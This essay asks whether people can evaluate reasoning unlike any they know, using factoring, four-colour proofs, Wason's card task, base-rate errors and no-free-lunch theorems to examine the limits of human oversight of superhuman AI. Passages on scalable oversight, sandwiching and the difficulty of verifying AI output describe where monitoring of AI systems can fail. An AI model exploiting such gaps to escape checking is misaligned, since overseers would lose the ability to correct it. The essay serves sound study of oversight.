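# Whether people can judge reasoning unlike any they have met, and what this means for overseeing superhuman AI

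## What it means to judge an argument

To judge an argument is to decide whether its reasons justify accepting its conclusion. People do this every day, mostly with arguments of a familiar general form. AI systems now write arguments too, and some may take forms that no reader has met. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a power grid's control software can ever enter a certain dangerous state. The output is "no", followed by sixty pages of reasoning, and she has to accept or reject the answer even though the reasoning is built on ideas that appear in none of her textbooks.

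Before such systems existed, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys described a situation like hers in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how human beings can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He was thinking of computer simulations, which run through more calculations than any group of people could retrace.

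The engineer can judge the argument by whether it seems right to her, by checking it, or by where it came from. A much smaller problem shows how these differ.

### Three ways of judging, on one small number

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051, that is, to write it as the product of two smaller whole numbers. He knew he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, but he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He started dividing too late and missed the problem. Someone who divides by the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before reaching 83, which works.

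Intuition is a judgement that arrives without conscious steps. It can be wrong. The number 8,051, for example, can easily look prime because it is odd, does not end in 5 and is not a multiple of 3, but it is not prime. Readers also rely on intuition, less noticeably, whenever they follow an argument. Every argument eventually depends on steps that a reader accepts because they seem obviously right, so a reader to whom nothing seemed obvious could not follow any argument.

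The trick that Pomerance missed is to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 83 and 97. A person who sees this grasps the answer, because she understands why the conclusion follows well enough to explain it and apply the idea to a new case. Given 9,991, she will notice that it is 100² − 3² and factor it as 97 × 103. She may also work out when the idea is of little use. Pomerance points out that every odd number that isn't prime is a difference of two squares, but the squares are easy to spot only when the two factors are close together.

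Grasping an argument includes being able to explain it, so other people can test for it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose such tests inside AI companies. The people responsible for a piece of research would explain it to independent auditors, without AI assistance, in something like a thesis defence. If they could not, that line of work would stop until they could.

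Checking an argument means confirming that each step, or the final result, meets a stated rule, and it doesn't require understanding the whole. For example, we can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them: 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 3 × 83 = 249 leaves 8,051. The checker need not know how anybody found the two numbers. But a check covers only what its rule covers. The multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors but doesn't show whether they can be factored further. The same limit applies to a formal proof, which is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a small program check every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof but not what the statement means.

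Last, a person can type 8,051 into a factoring calculator, read "83 × 97" and believe it. This is deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of who or what produced it. Deference can be sensible. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), observes that chess players trust the top programs because these are unquestionably better than people, even where no one understands the moves. That trust is based on wins that anyone can see. Deferring to a source with no such record is closer to guessing.

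People also disagree about which sources deserve trust. In 1977 an audience in Berkeley heard about a new proof that combined long hand calculations with computer calculations. Kenneth Appel, one of its creators, later said that listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

In practice people mix the three. Someone who multiplies 83 × 97 on paper uses a rule she probably took on trust from a teacher, and at each line she relies on her sense that the line is right.

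### Finding and checking

The factoring example is convenient because an answer takes much longer to find than to check, and the gap widens with larger numbers. Pomerance mentions a 129-digit number that a 1976 magazine column estimated would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. It was factored in 1994 with a faster method, but confirming the answer took only a long multiplication.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike bases much of his case for supervising AI on a general principle he states in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning. A programmer who would not have found a bug alone can often confirm it once somebody points to the line. A similar but precise conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP, implies that some problems have no fast method of finding a solution, even though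 a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

Judging work is usually easier than producing it, but there are important exceptions. Leike himself notes that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen points out that a book summary may read smoothly and still be wrong. Checking it might mean reading the book, which takes far longer than the machine took to write the summary. She also notes that the result of a chess game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move in it. Most people can tell when a first grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral work.

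How hard a claim is to check also depends on its form. A reader can confirm that 83 is a factor of 8,051 with one division. To confirm that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, she needs an argument or a long search. The engineer's answer is of this second kind, because it claims that her software *never* enters the dangerous state. No single run of the software can confirm that, so she would have to check all sixty pages of the argument.

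### What "never encountered" can mean

Her sixty pages might be unfamiliar in subject, form or length. These should be treated separately because they interfere with different ways of judging.

Sometimes only the subject of an argument is new. A lawyer reading about crop genetics may know none of the terms and still recognise the form of the argument: two groups of plants differed only in their treatment and had different yields, so the treatment probably caused the difference. She can learn the facts she lacks. Until she does, she has the familiar problem of telling a sound expert from one who is merely fluent. Leike remarks that anybody who runs a company faces this problem. A member of his audience said he had heard physicists talk about quantum gravity, which he did not really understand, and had learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Methods that use AI critics and debates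 to help a human judge start from much the same idea.

A new form of argument is a different matter. A pattern of reasoning is a general form of inference, or a regularity, that many particular arguments share, and a reader can meet one for which nothing in her experience has prepared her. The history of factoring has a small example. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik improved on the two-squares trick, and Pomerance shows how the improvement works on 2,041:

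- The squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51 exceed 2,041 by 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these four numbers is a square, but their product is: it equals 50,400².
- Divide 50,400 by 2,041 and keep the remainder, 1,416. Do the same with 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 and keep the remainder, 311.
- Subtract one remainder from the other, which gives 1,105. The largest number that divides both 1,105 and 2,041 is 13, and 2,041 = 13 × 157.

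A newcomer can check every line with a calculator and still have no idea why anybody would multiply those four numbers. Nor can they tell by intuition whether the method works. But the explanation is short. The squares of 1,416 and 311 leave the same remainder on division by 2,041, so 2,041 divides their difference, which is (1,416 − 311) × (1,416 + 311). It does not divide either bracket alone, so its prime factors must be split between the two, and the last step finds one of those factors.

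In this case, a few sentences turn a successful check into understanding. Nobody knows whether such sentences exist for every pattern an AI system might come to use, and the deeper doubts about human limits bear on this question. One is that evolution fitted human intuition to the ancestral environment, the conditions before farming, writing and mathematics. Another concerns inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data equally well. A learner with such a bias will be slow to see some patterns or will miss them. The most radical doubt is cognitive closure, the claim that some truths are permanently beyond a given kind of mind. But people do learn new patterns, and what players have learned from Go and chess programs is some of the best evidence of how far such learning can go.

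It is far from clear how often AI systems reason in new forms. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares how AI-written and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* draw on earlier results, and reports a distinctive AI style. This may help explain why some mathematicians find AI proofs hard to interpret, but a proof can use an unusual choice of earlier results and still proceed by ordinary steps of deduction. Carter expects AI science to differ more, using concepts that do not map onto human ones. This is a forecast, and he acknowledges that chess, his main example, has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

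Finally, an argument can be too large to hold in mind even when its subject and form are familiar. The standard example is the computer-assisted proof that divided the Berkeley audience. It established the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof follows the old plan of assuming that a smallest counterexample exists, listing configurations of which the counterexample must contain at least one, and deriving a contradiction. But there are more than a thousand cases, too many to work through in practice without a computer.

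Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, apply a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler to the proof of the four-colour theorem. A proof is locally surveyable if people can verify it step by step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A mathematician may well see why the four-colour plan would work without being able to go through the cases. A newcomer to Kraitchik's recipe is in the opposite position, having verified all the steps without seeing their point.

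Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof that depends on trust in a machine changes what mathematicians mean by "proof". Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification, and that a correct proof that nobody can follow is still a proof in the usual sense. Teller seems right, and the same distinction applies to AI. Whether an argument is sound is a separate question from whether any human can tell.

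The problem AI companies already face is also one of size. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content goes beyond expert understanding. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Recognising, learning and overseeing

The central question therefore has three parts. Can people already recognise correct reasoning when it is unfamiliar? If not, could they learn to? And if they cannot learn to recognise some of it, can they still oversee the system that produces it?

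Humphreys distinguishes a present inability from a permanent one. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if her nature makes such knowledge impossible. Kraitchik's method is opaque to most people but essentially opaque to very few. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to everybody because they are too fast and too complex. Scientists use them anyway, which is a reason not to assume that a "no" to the first two questions settles the third.

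People disagree about how much a loss of understanding would matter. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI-written mathematics, calls for proofs to be accepted only once they have been explained. It quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who disagrees and welcomes useful truths that AI can generate and confirm, whether or not people understand them. It also quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. If Doğan's doubt is justified, the second question has a more hopeful answer than the first.

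A superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at a given task, so one system can be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another. In chess, people can no longer beat the best programs, and Carter reports that the World Computer Chess Championship ended after 2024 because its organisers saw no research value in making them stronger. In mathematics, *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow, together with a formal version in Lean, and that mathematicians expected to need weeks to understand it. In AI research, human judgement still plays a part, even in the work that AI leads. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task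 from start to finish while a person supervised, corrected the course and approved the output.

Supervision of this kind is a form of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues add that, to intervene, the overseer needs enough control to act and enough understanding to recognise when to act. An overseer without these is responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

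Someone who multiplies out two proposed factors can catch a wrong answer without knowing how the factoring program works. The engineer has no such test for her sixty pages. Researchers are developing scalable oversight for people in her position, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) concerns systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A 2016 definition covers only making good use of limited human supervision, which fits the problem of having too much work to check better than the problem of work that is too hard to check. Leike expects the difficulty to grow because AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that systems can do, but does not by itself raise the difficulty of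 the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

If nobody can judge the answers, nobody can tell whether a method for judging them works. Bowman and colleagues avoid this problem with *sandwiching*, a design they take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They choose tasks that a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the outcome only at the end. By definition, no expert is better than a superhuman system, so a method that passes this test still has to work where the test can't be run. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

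## How evolution may have shaped which arguments seem right

The feeling that a step is obviously right, on which every reader of an argument relies, has a history. The human mind evolved in conditions without proofs, statistics or software, and what seems right to people may suit those conditions better than the arguments they now have to judge. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose quick judgements worked in the ancestral environment.
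2. Some regularities held throughout that environment for a very long time. It paid to rely on them at once and without doubt, so the matching judgements came to seem self-evident.
3. The sense of self-evidence therefore tracks what was useful there. It need not track validity everywhere. (An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are.)
4. So a correct pattern of reasoning may seem wrong to people, and an incorrect one may seem obvious.

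Few people would dispute that natural selection shaped quick judgement in some way. It is much less certain that selection produced the feeling that a claim is self-evident, or that this feeling misleads people about logic as well as about space and chance.

### A geometry that seemed necessary

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a version of this argument in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), and *Evolution and Self Evidence* (Robinson, 1996) summarises it. If a feature of the world stays constant for long enough, creatures can evolve to take it for granted. A creature has a small advantage if it reaches the matching belief quickly and keeps it when superficial details change.

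Nozick's example is Euclidean geometry, the school geometry in which the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees. For some two thousand years it seemed that space had to be this way. Physicists now regard it as a very good approximation that is measurably wrong near massive bodies such as the sun. Robinson notes that the error will never determine whether an animal fights, flees, feeds or mates successfully. Nozick suggests that ancestors who found Euclidean geometry self-evident drew inferences faster, held beliefs close enough to the truth and avoided worse mistakes.

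Nozick extends the idea to logic. The philosopher Joshua Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, quotes his suggestion that logical principles may seem self-evident because "they are true, even if only contingently, even just 'true enough'". (A contingent truth is one that could have been false.) The University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality* contrasts this with the less cautious view that the rules of logic are merely wired into us and may have nothing to do with truth. Nozick also applies the idea to some old philosophical problems, such as how anyone can justify the belief that other people have minds. He thinks evolution built such assumptions into us, so human reason never needed the ability to justify them.

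Robinson accepts that evolution fitted animals' perception to roughly Euclidean space, but he denies that this explains any belief about geometry. Selection acts on what animals do. In a 1930 experiment he describes, rats learned three routes to food, each longer than the last, with the second joining the first partway along. When the first route was blocked before the junction, the rats tried the second. When the block was after the junction, closing both routes, they went straight to the third. The rats made a kind of spatial inference, yet nobody would say they believe that space is flat. Such general beliefs seem to need language, and Robinson thinks they match our habits because language would be useless if it did not fit what we perceive.

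This objection weakens the second step of the argument. If selection worked on skills and habits, we can't directly infer which general statements will seem self-evident. But the conclusion still largely holds, because beliefs that have to fit human perception will share its limits. The example is also encouraging, because mathematicians worked out non-Euclidean geometries and physicists tested them, even though space looks no more curved to anyone now than it did to Euclid.

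### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle, now called the selection task, that tests how people reason with a very simple logical form. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) gives a standard version. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other. Which cards does a person need to turn over to judge whether the rule is true?

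The answer is the A and the 8. The A might have a number other than 7 on its back, and the 8 might have an A. The 7 can't break the rule, since the rule doesn't say that every 7 has an A behind it. Only around 10% of people choose correctly. Most choose the A and the 7, or just the A.

People do far better when the rule is social. In a version from 1982, the participant plays a police officer checking four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 24 and one is 16. The rule is that anybody drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see that the officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, put the success rate for standard rules of this kind at more than 50%.

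Both rules have the form "if P, then Q", and for both the right cards are the ones that show P and not-Q. In later experiments, people did well with unfamiliar and even abstract rules about what somebody may or must do, while familiar, concrete rules that only described how things were did not reliably help. These results ruled out what psychologists had first supposed, that the bar was easier because it was concrete and familiar. The tasks also differ in that people have to find out whether the letter rule is true, whereas they take the drinking rule as given and look for someone who is breaking it.

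The usual wrong answer is fairly sensible. To test whether all ravens are black, it is better to look at ravens than to search through things that aren't black. Sperber and colleagues use a small calculation to make the same point about the cards. Suppose the A and the 8 each have an even chance of breaking the rule, independently of each other. Someone who turns over only the A and judges the rule by it will be wrong only if the A fits the rule and the 8 breaks it. That happens a quarter of the time, so she is right three times in four. If the evolutionary argument is right, we should expect habits like this, which work well in practice but fall short of what logic requires.

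### Detecting cheats or picturing exceptions

The psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed in 1989 that people do well on the bar problem because they evolved to detect cheats. Cooperation can't last if too many individuals take its benefits without contributing their share. Sperber and Girotto, critics of her theory, illustrate the problem with vampire bats, which share blood. A bat can apparently spot a cheat by its full stomach and its failure to regurgitate anything for others. Human bargains vary too much for a single cue like this to work. Cosmides concluded that people must have a specialised mental procedure for reasoning about social contracts and noticing who has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement.

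To test this, Cosmides invented bargains that no participant could have met. In one, the men of a tribe prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac, and the rule is that a man who eats it must have a facial tattoo. Most participants correctly chose the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo. She inferred that people have a special ability to reason about contracts but lack a general logical ability that would solve every version of the task.

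If she is right, the selection task is a striking example of what the evolutionary argument predicts, since people fail with a logical form unless its content matches a problem their ancestors faced. People would probably also struggle to judge new patterns of reasoning, because most of these will not match any such problem.

Sperber and colleagues explain the same results differently. In their view, most participants do not reason about the cards at all, but choose whichever ones seem relevant as they take in the wording. *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* (Oaksford and Chater, 1995) summarises the theory they apply, in which relevant information has the greatest effect on what a person thinks for the least effort. People therefore draw the easiest testable consequences from the rule, stop once these make the rule seem relevant enough, and choose the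 cards that bear on them. In the version with letters and numbers, an A with a 7 comes to mind first. To succeed, a person has to think of an A without a 7, the combination that the rule excludes.

People should therefore succeed in any subject once the excluded combination is easy to picture and worth knowing about. In one test, which involved no bargains or cheats, participants played a journalist visiting an invented country whose prince has abolished unemployment benefits and boasts that if a person is of working age, then this person has a job. The rule excludes a person of working age without a job, for which there is an everyday word, "unemployed", and 70% of participants chose correctly. Only 25% did when the prince said instead that if a person is older than 65, then this person is without a job. This rule excludes a person over 65 with a job, a combination that has no familiar name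 and that nobody in the story cares about.

People can also fail with a social rule. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) tested the same participants in different settings with the rule that anyone travelling to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When participants checked whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed the rule, 62% chose the right cards. When they were told that the rule was no longer in force and were asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose the right cards, and 71% picked the clients who might have obeyed.

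An older result supports the same conclusion. If the rule is negative, so that an A on one side means there is *not* a 7 on the other, about 60% of people correctly turn over the A and the 7. The cards are still abstract, but the words "not a 7" make people think of the 7.

These experiments show that people can solve the task without a contract or a cheat, but they don't rule out a special ability to detect cheats. Sperber and Girotto say only that nobody has properly tested for one. Cosmides and Tooby, with Laurence Fiddick, defended their reading in 2000, arguing that when a specialised mechanism and a general one both apply, the specialised one should take over.

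Both explanations are evolutionary, since Sperber and Girotto also think that people evolved a special capacity for understanding what others mean. But the explanations have different implications for unfamiliar reasoning. If people succeed because a task involves an ancestral problem such as cheating, there may be no way to make many correct patterns of reasoning seem right to them. If they succeed because they can easily picture the relevant case, the right wording could make a pattern clear in any subject. The experiment with the prince favours this more hopeful view, at least for "if P, then Q".

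### Judging chances

The clearest examples of incorrect patterns of reasoning that seem obviously right concern probability. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then ranked several statements about her by probability. Of those with no training in statistics, 89% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85% of a group of Stanford graduate students in decision science made the same mistake.

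The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer to a reasoning problem, but that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", insisting on the wrong one. So a person can understand why a judgement is mistaken and still feel that it is right. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. When people say they are 100% confident in their answers to hard factual questions, only about 80% of those answers are correct. Neither warning them about overconfidence nor offering them money for accuracy makes a significant difference.

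Many people also go wrong over medical tests. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of the cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of the women who don't have cancer. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? By Bayes's rule, it is the probability of having cancer and testing positive, divided by the total probability of testing positive:

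(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

The same problem is much easier when stated as counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer. Counts like these, which keep the groups at their actual sizes, are called natural frequencies.

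People who work with medical tests make the error too. In 1978 researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The correct answer is about 2%. Only 18% came close, while 45% answered 95%, ignoring how rare the disease was. When Cosmides and Tooby put the same question to 25 Stanford undergraduates, 3 gave the correct answer and 14 said 95%.

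Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage in 1995, and Cosmides and Tooby in 1996, argued that such results have more to do with percentages than with human reasoning. People in the ancestral environment rarely if ever encountered a percentage or the probability of a single event. They saw events one after another and could remember that 5 of the last 20 hunts in the north canyon had succeeded. A count also includes the sample size, which a percentage leaves out. "A 25% chance" could come from 20 hunts or from only 4, and the larger sample deserves more trust. If people evolved to reason about chance at all, they should therefore reason best from counts. Samuels and colleagues report that performance improves dramatically when problems are presented in a form closer to what our ancestors faced, though they add that researchers disagree about why.

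One reply is that the counts help only because they make the nested sets visible. The 8 women with cancer are plainly part of the 103 with positive results, who are part of the 1,000. This reply has force because the problem can also be made easy with percentages, which no hunter-gatherer ever saw. Suppose the question had stated that 0.8% of all the women have cancer and test positive, and that another 9.5% test positive without having cancer. The multiplications that people found hard would already be done, leaving one addition and one division.

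So the benefit of presenting information as counts is weak evidence that people evolved a mechanism for using counts. It is better evidence that people can follow a correct pattern of reasoning when it is presented one way and reject its conclusion when it is presented another. Whether they can be taught to change the presentation themselves is a separate question.

### Whether intuition can be wrong about reasoning

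The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment can show human reasoning to be faulty, because human intuition supplies the standard of good reasoning. If he is right, a pattern of reasoning that seemed right to everybody, even after careful thought, could not be incorrect, and the evolutionary argument fails at its last step.

A defender of Cohen has to explain why people make mistakes, and can do so with a distinction from linguistics. *Competence* is the set of rules that a person has internalised, and *performance* is what she manages to do with them, given limited memory and attention. Samuels and colleagues give the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." It means that he wanted something, it cost a certain amount, and what that amount would buy in Germany was amazing. The sentence probably follows the rules of English, but it seems like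 nonsense because readers can't keep track of the nesting in short-term memory. Perhaps the errors in reasoning experiments are also failures of performance, made by people whose underlying rules are sound.

Another experiment by Kahneman and Tversky shows how hard it can be to tell whether people have grasped a rule. Some participants learned that a group of 100 people consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. They read about "Dick", a man of high ability and motivation whose colleagues liked him, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. The description says nothing about his profession, so the right answer was 30% or 70%, depending on the group. The median answer was 50% for both. Yet when participants were later asked about a member of the group they knew nothing about, the median answers were exactly 30% and 70%. Cohen's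 defenders can point out that the participants evidently had the correct rule, because they used it when nothing distracted them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued instead that people's grasp of the rule must be very weak if useless information is enough to make them drop it.

Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet explain why it makes sense to criticise the rules people reason by. French and Chinese speakers have internalised different grammars, and nobody asks which grammar is correct, but we do ask this about rules of reasoning. If Adam's internal rules leave out base rates (how common a thing is to begin with) and Bertha's don't, it is natural to say that Bertha reasons better. Even if everyone shared Adam's rules, it would still make sense to criticise them.

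The comparison has a standard outside anyone's intuition. If Adam predicts that 95% of people with a positive result have the disease, he can follow up a thousand such patients and count how many do. That is a good answer to Cohen about particular intuitions. But Cohen was right that people can't test all their intuitions at once, because they have to rely on some to check the others. Adam has to trust his counting, and his sense that the count settles the question, before he can correct his view of the test.

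### How people came to be reliable about logic

Schechter starts from the opposite puzzle, which is how people came to be reliable about simple logical truths, such as that every walrus is a walrus. People are mostly right about these truths when they reflect on them, but they don't learn them by seeing or hearing them.

His answer is that people are right about logical truths because they use reliable rules of deduction, and that they have these rules because the rules helped their ancestors. Deduction helps by turning information people already have into a form they can act on. Suppose someone believes that a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it isn't in the first. In a sense, these two beliefs already contain the conclusion that it's in the second, but until the person draws that conclusion, they don't know which grove to avoid.

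Ancestors who reasoned well about predators had more children, but nobody had more children by reasoning well about algebraic geometry or the geology of Mars. The evolutionary argument therefore has to explain why rules that selection tested on a few simple subjects should hold for every subject. Schechter replies that their generality is a by-product of selection for rules that worked in the cases that mattered and took little memory and effort to store and use. The simplest such rules happen to be valid everywhere. A rule that allowed the step from "A or B" and "not B" to "A" for predators, but not for numbers, would be more complicated because it would need extra conditions.

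Stich pointed out that evolution may favor a fast mechanism that uses few resources over a more accurate one. An animal that flees from ten harmless noises may outlive one that waits to be sure. Schechter accepts this in general but thinks deduction is different. It is slow and applies to any subject, and accuracy is worth the effort because people use deduction when they have time and a mistake could have serious consequences, as in long-term planning.

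Schechter claims only that an evolutionary explanation is possible, and leaves the details to further research. Still, his reply suggests a limit to the argument from evolution. Selection produces useful approximations when the exact truth would take more resources to represent, as with the curvature of space. In basic deduction, the exact rule is also the simple one, so people have more reason to trust their sense that a single deductive step is valid than their sense of what space must be like or how likely something is. This helps people check an AI-written proof that proceeds by ordinary steps. It helps less with an argument whose steps are unfamiliar judgements of probability, and it does not make sixty pages of valid steps easier to hold in mind.

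### Whether the argument undermines itself

Schechter objects that anyone who concludes that human reasoning is unreliable on every subject remote from survival has relied on reasoning about such a subject. The theory of evolution is itself a product of human reasoning, and our ancestors did not survive by thinking about natural selection. He adds that such sweeping distrust is hard to reconcile with human successes, such as working out how to get an astronaut to the Moon.

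We can't use evolution to justify human reasoning without circularity either. In *Are logical inferences hardwired into our brains?*, the philosopher Alexander George (2005) sketches how evolution might have made one inference compelling: if a tiger is nearby, it's best to run; a tiger is nearby; so it's best to run. People who failed to see this would have left fewer descendants. But George points out that his story doesn't justify the inference, because he assumed it was correct and then explained why people find it so.

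A narrower version of the argument avoids the objection. It relies on some kinds of intuition to show that others are unreliable, much as a person uses a ruler to find that two lines in an optical illusion are equally long. Philosophers often make such distinctions between subjects. *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability* (Dogramaci, 2022) reports that many philosophers are fairly confident that evolution can explain why perception is reliable but doubt that it could do the same for moral beliefs.

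But the narrower version depends on having an independent way to check what seems right. Astronomers could measure how light bends near the sun, a hospital can count how many patients with positive results are ill, and anyone who doubts the answer to Wason's puzzle can turn over all four cards. The engineer from earlier might find one step of her sixty pages absurd and have nothing to measure or count. The step would feel just as absurd whether it was wrong or only unlike anything her ancestors needed to judge.

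## Why every learner misses some patterns

Every learner has blind spots, so we don't need evolution to explain why humans have them. Anything that learns from examples has to generalize beyond them, which requires an inductive bias towards some patterns. This bias helps when the world follows a pattern the learner prefers, but misleads the learner when it doesn't.

### Four rules left

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use bowls of oatmeal to explain why every learner misses some patterns in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A complete rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

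Suppose someone has tried every kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and disliked all six. Four of the 256 rules still fit:

- No oatmeal is tasty.
- Oatmeal is tasty whenever it is hot and bright.
- Oatmeal is tasty only when it is hot, bright and reeking.
- Oatmeal is tasty only when it is hot, bright and not reeking.

The next bowl is hot and bright and doesn't reek. Six breakfasts have eliminated 252 of the 256 rules, but this bowl is tasty under half of the four that remain, just as it was under half of the original 256. A person with no preference among the four rules can therefore predict no better than chance whether it is tasty.

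Most people would expect another bad bowl because they prefer the rule that no oatmeal is tasty. This bias lets them make a prediction. If their rule is true, they will be right about both untried kinds. If all hot, bright oatmeal is tasty, they will be wrong about both. Under either of the other two rules, they will be right about one. Any other way of predicting, including the opposite habit of expecting good bowls after a run of bad ones, also gets both kinds right under one rule, neither under another, and one under each of the remaining two.

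### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible pattern gets equal weight, all learning methods do equally well on average, and each gets half of the unseen yes-or-no cases wrong.

Wolpert also applied this to how scientists choose between prediction methods. They often set some data aside and choose the method that predicts those data best. Averaged over all patterns, choosing the method that predicts them worst would work just as well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he adds that scientists who favour the usual procedure must in effect be assuming that some patterns are more likely than others.

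The argument's weak point is that it treats all 256 rules as equally likely. Each kind of oatmeal then has an even chance of being tasty regardless of the others, as if decided by a coin toss, so knowing about six kinds doesn't help anyone predict the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore say that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the more modest conclusion that no method working from data alone succeeds on every pattern, so every such method has a bias.

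The patterns people meet may be far from a random selection. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, suit this structure well. A preference for simple patterns is enough to learn them. We therefore can't use the theorems to estimate how many patterns people miss in nature, mathematics or software.

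### A pattern built to defeat the learner

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can eventually catch every pattern that computer programs could produce. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out formal rules for reasoning from past cases to future ones.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. A learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and before each digit gives the probability that it will be a 1. If the learner is computable, meaning that a program could carry out its method, another program can produce a sequence like this:

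1. Run the learner on the digits so far.
2. Find the digit that the learner considers less probable, or choose either one if they are equally probable.
3. Make it the next digit of the sequence, and return to step 1.

The sequence follows an exact recipe, yet the learner never gives the correct digit more than a 50% chance.

A simple learner might always bet on the digit that has been more common so far, and on 1 if there is a tie. We can defeat it by making each digit the opposite of its bet. It begins with a tie and bets on 1, so the first digit is 0. Now 0 is more common, so it bets on 0 and the next digit is 1. That restores the tie, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The learner is wrong every time, even though a child would notice the pattern. We could add a rule for alternating digits, but the improved learner would also be a program, so the same procedure would produce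 a different sequence to defeat it.

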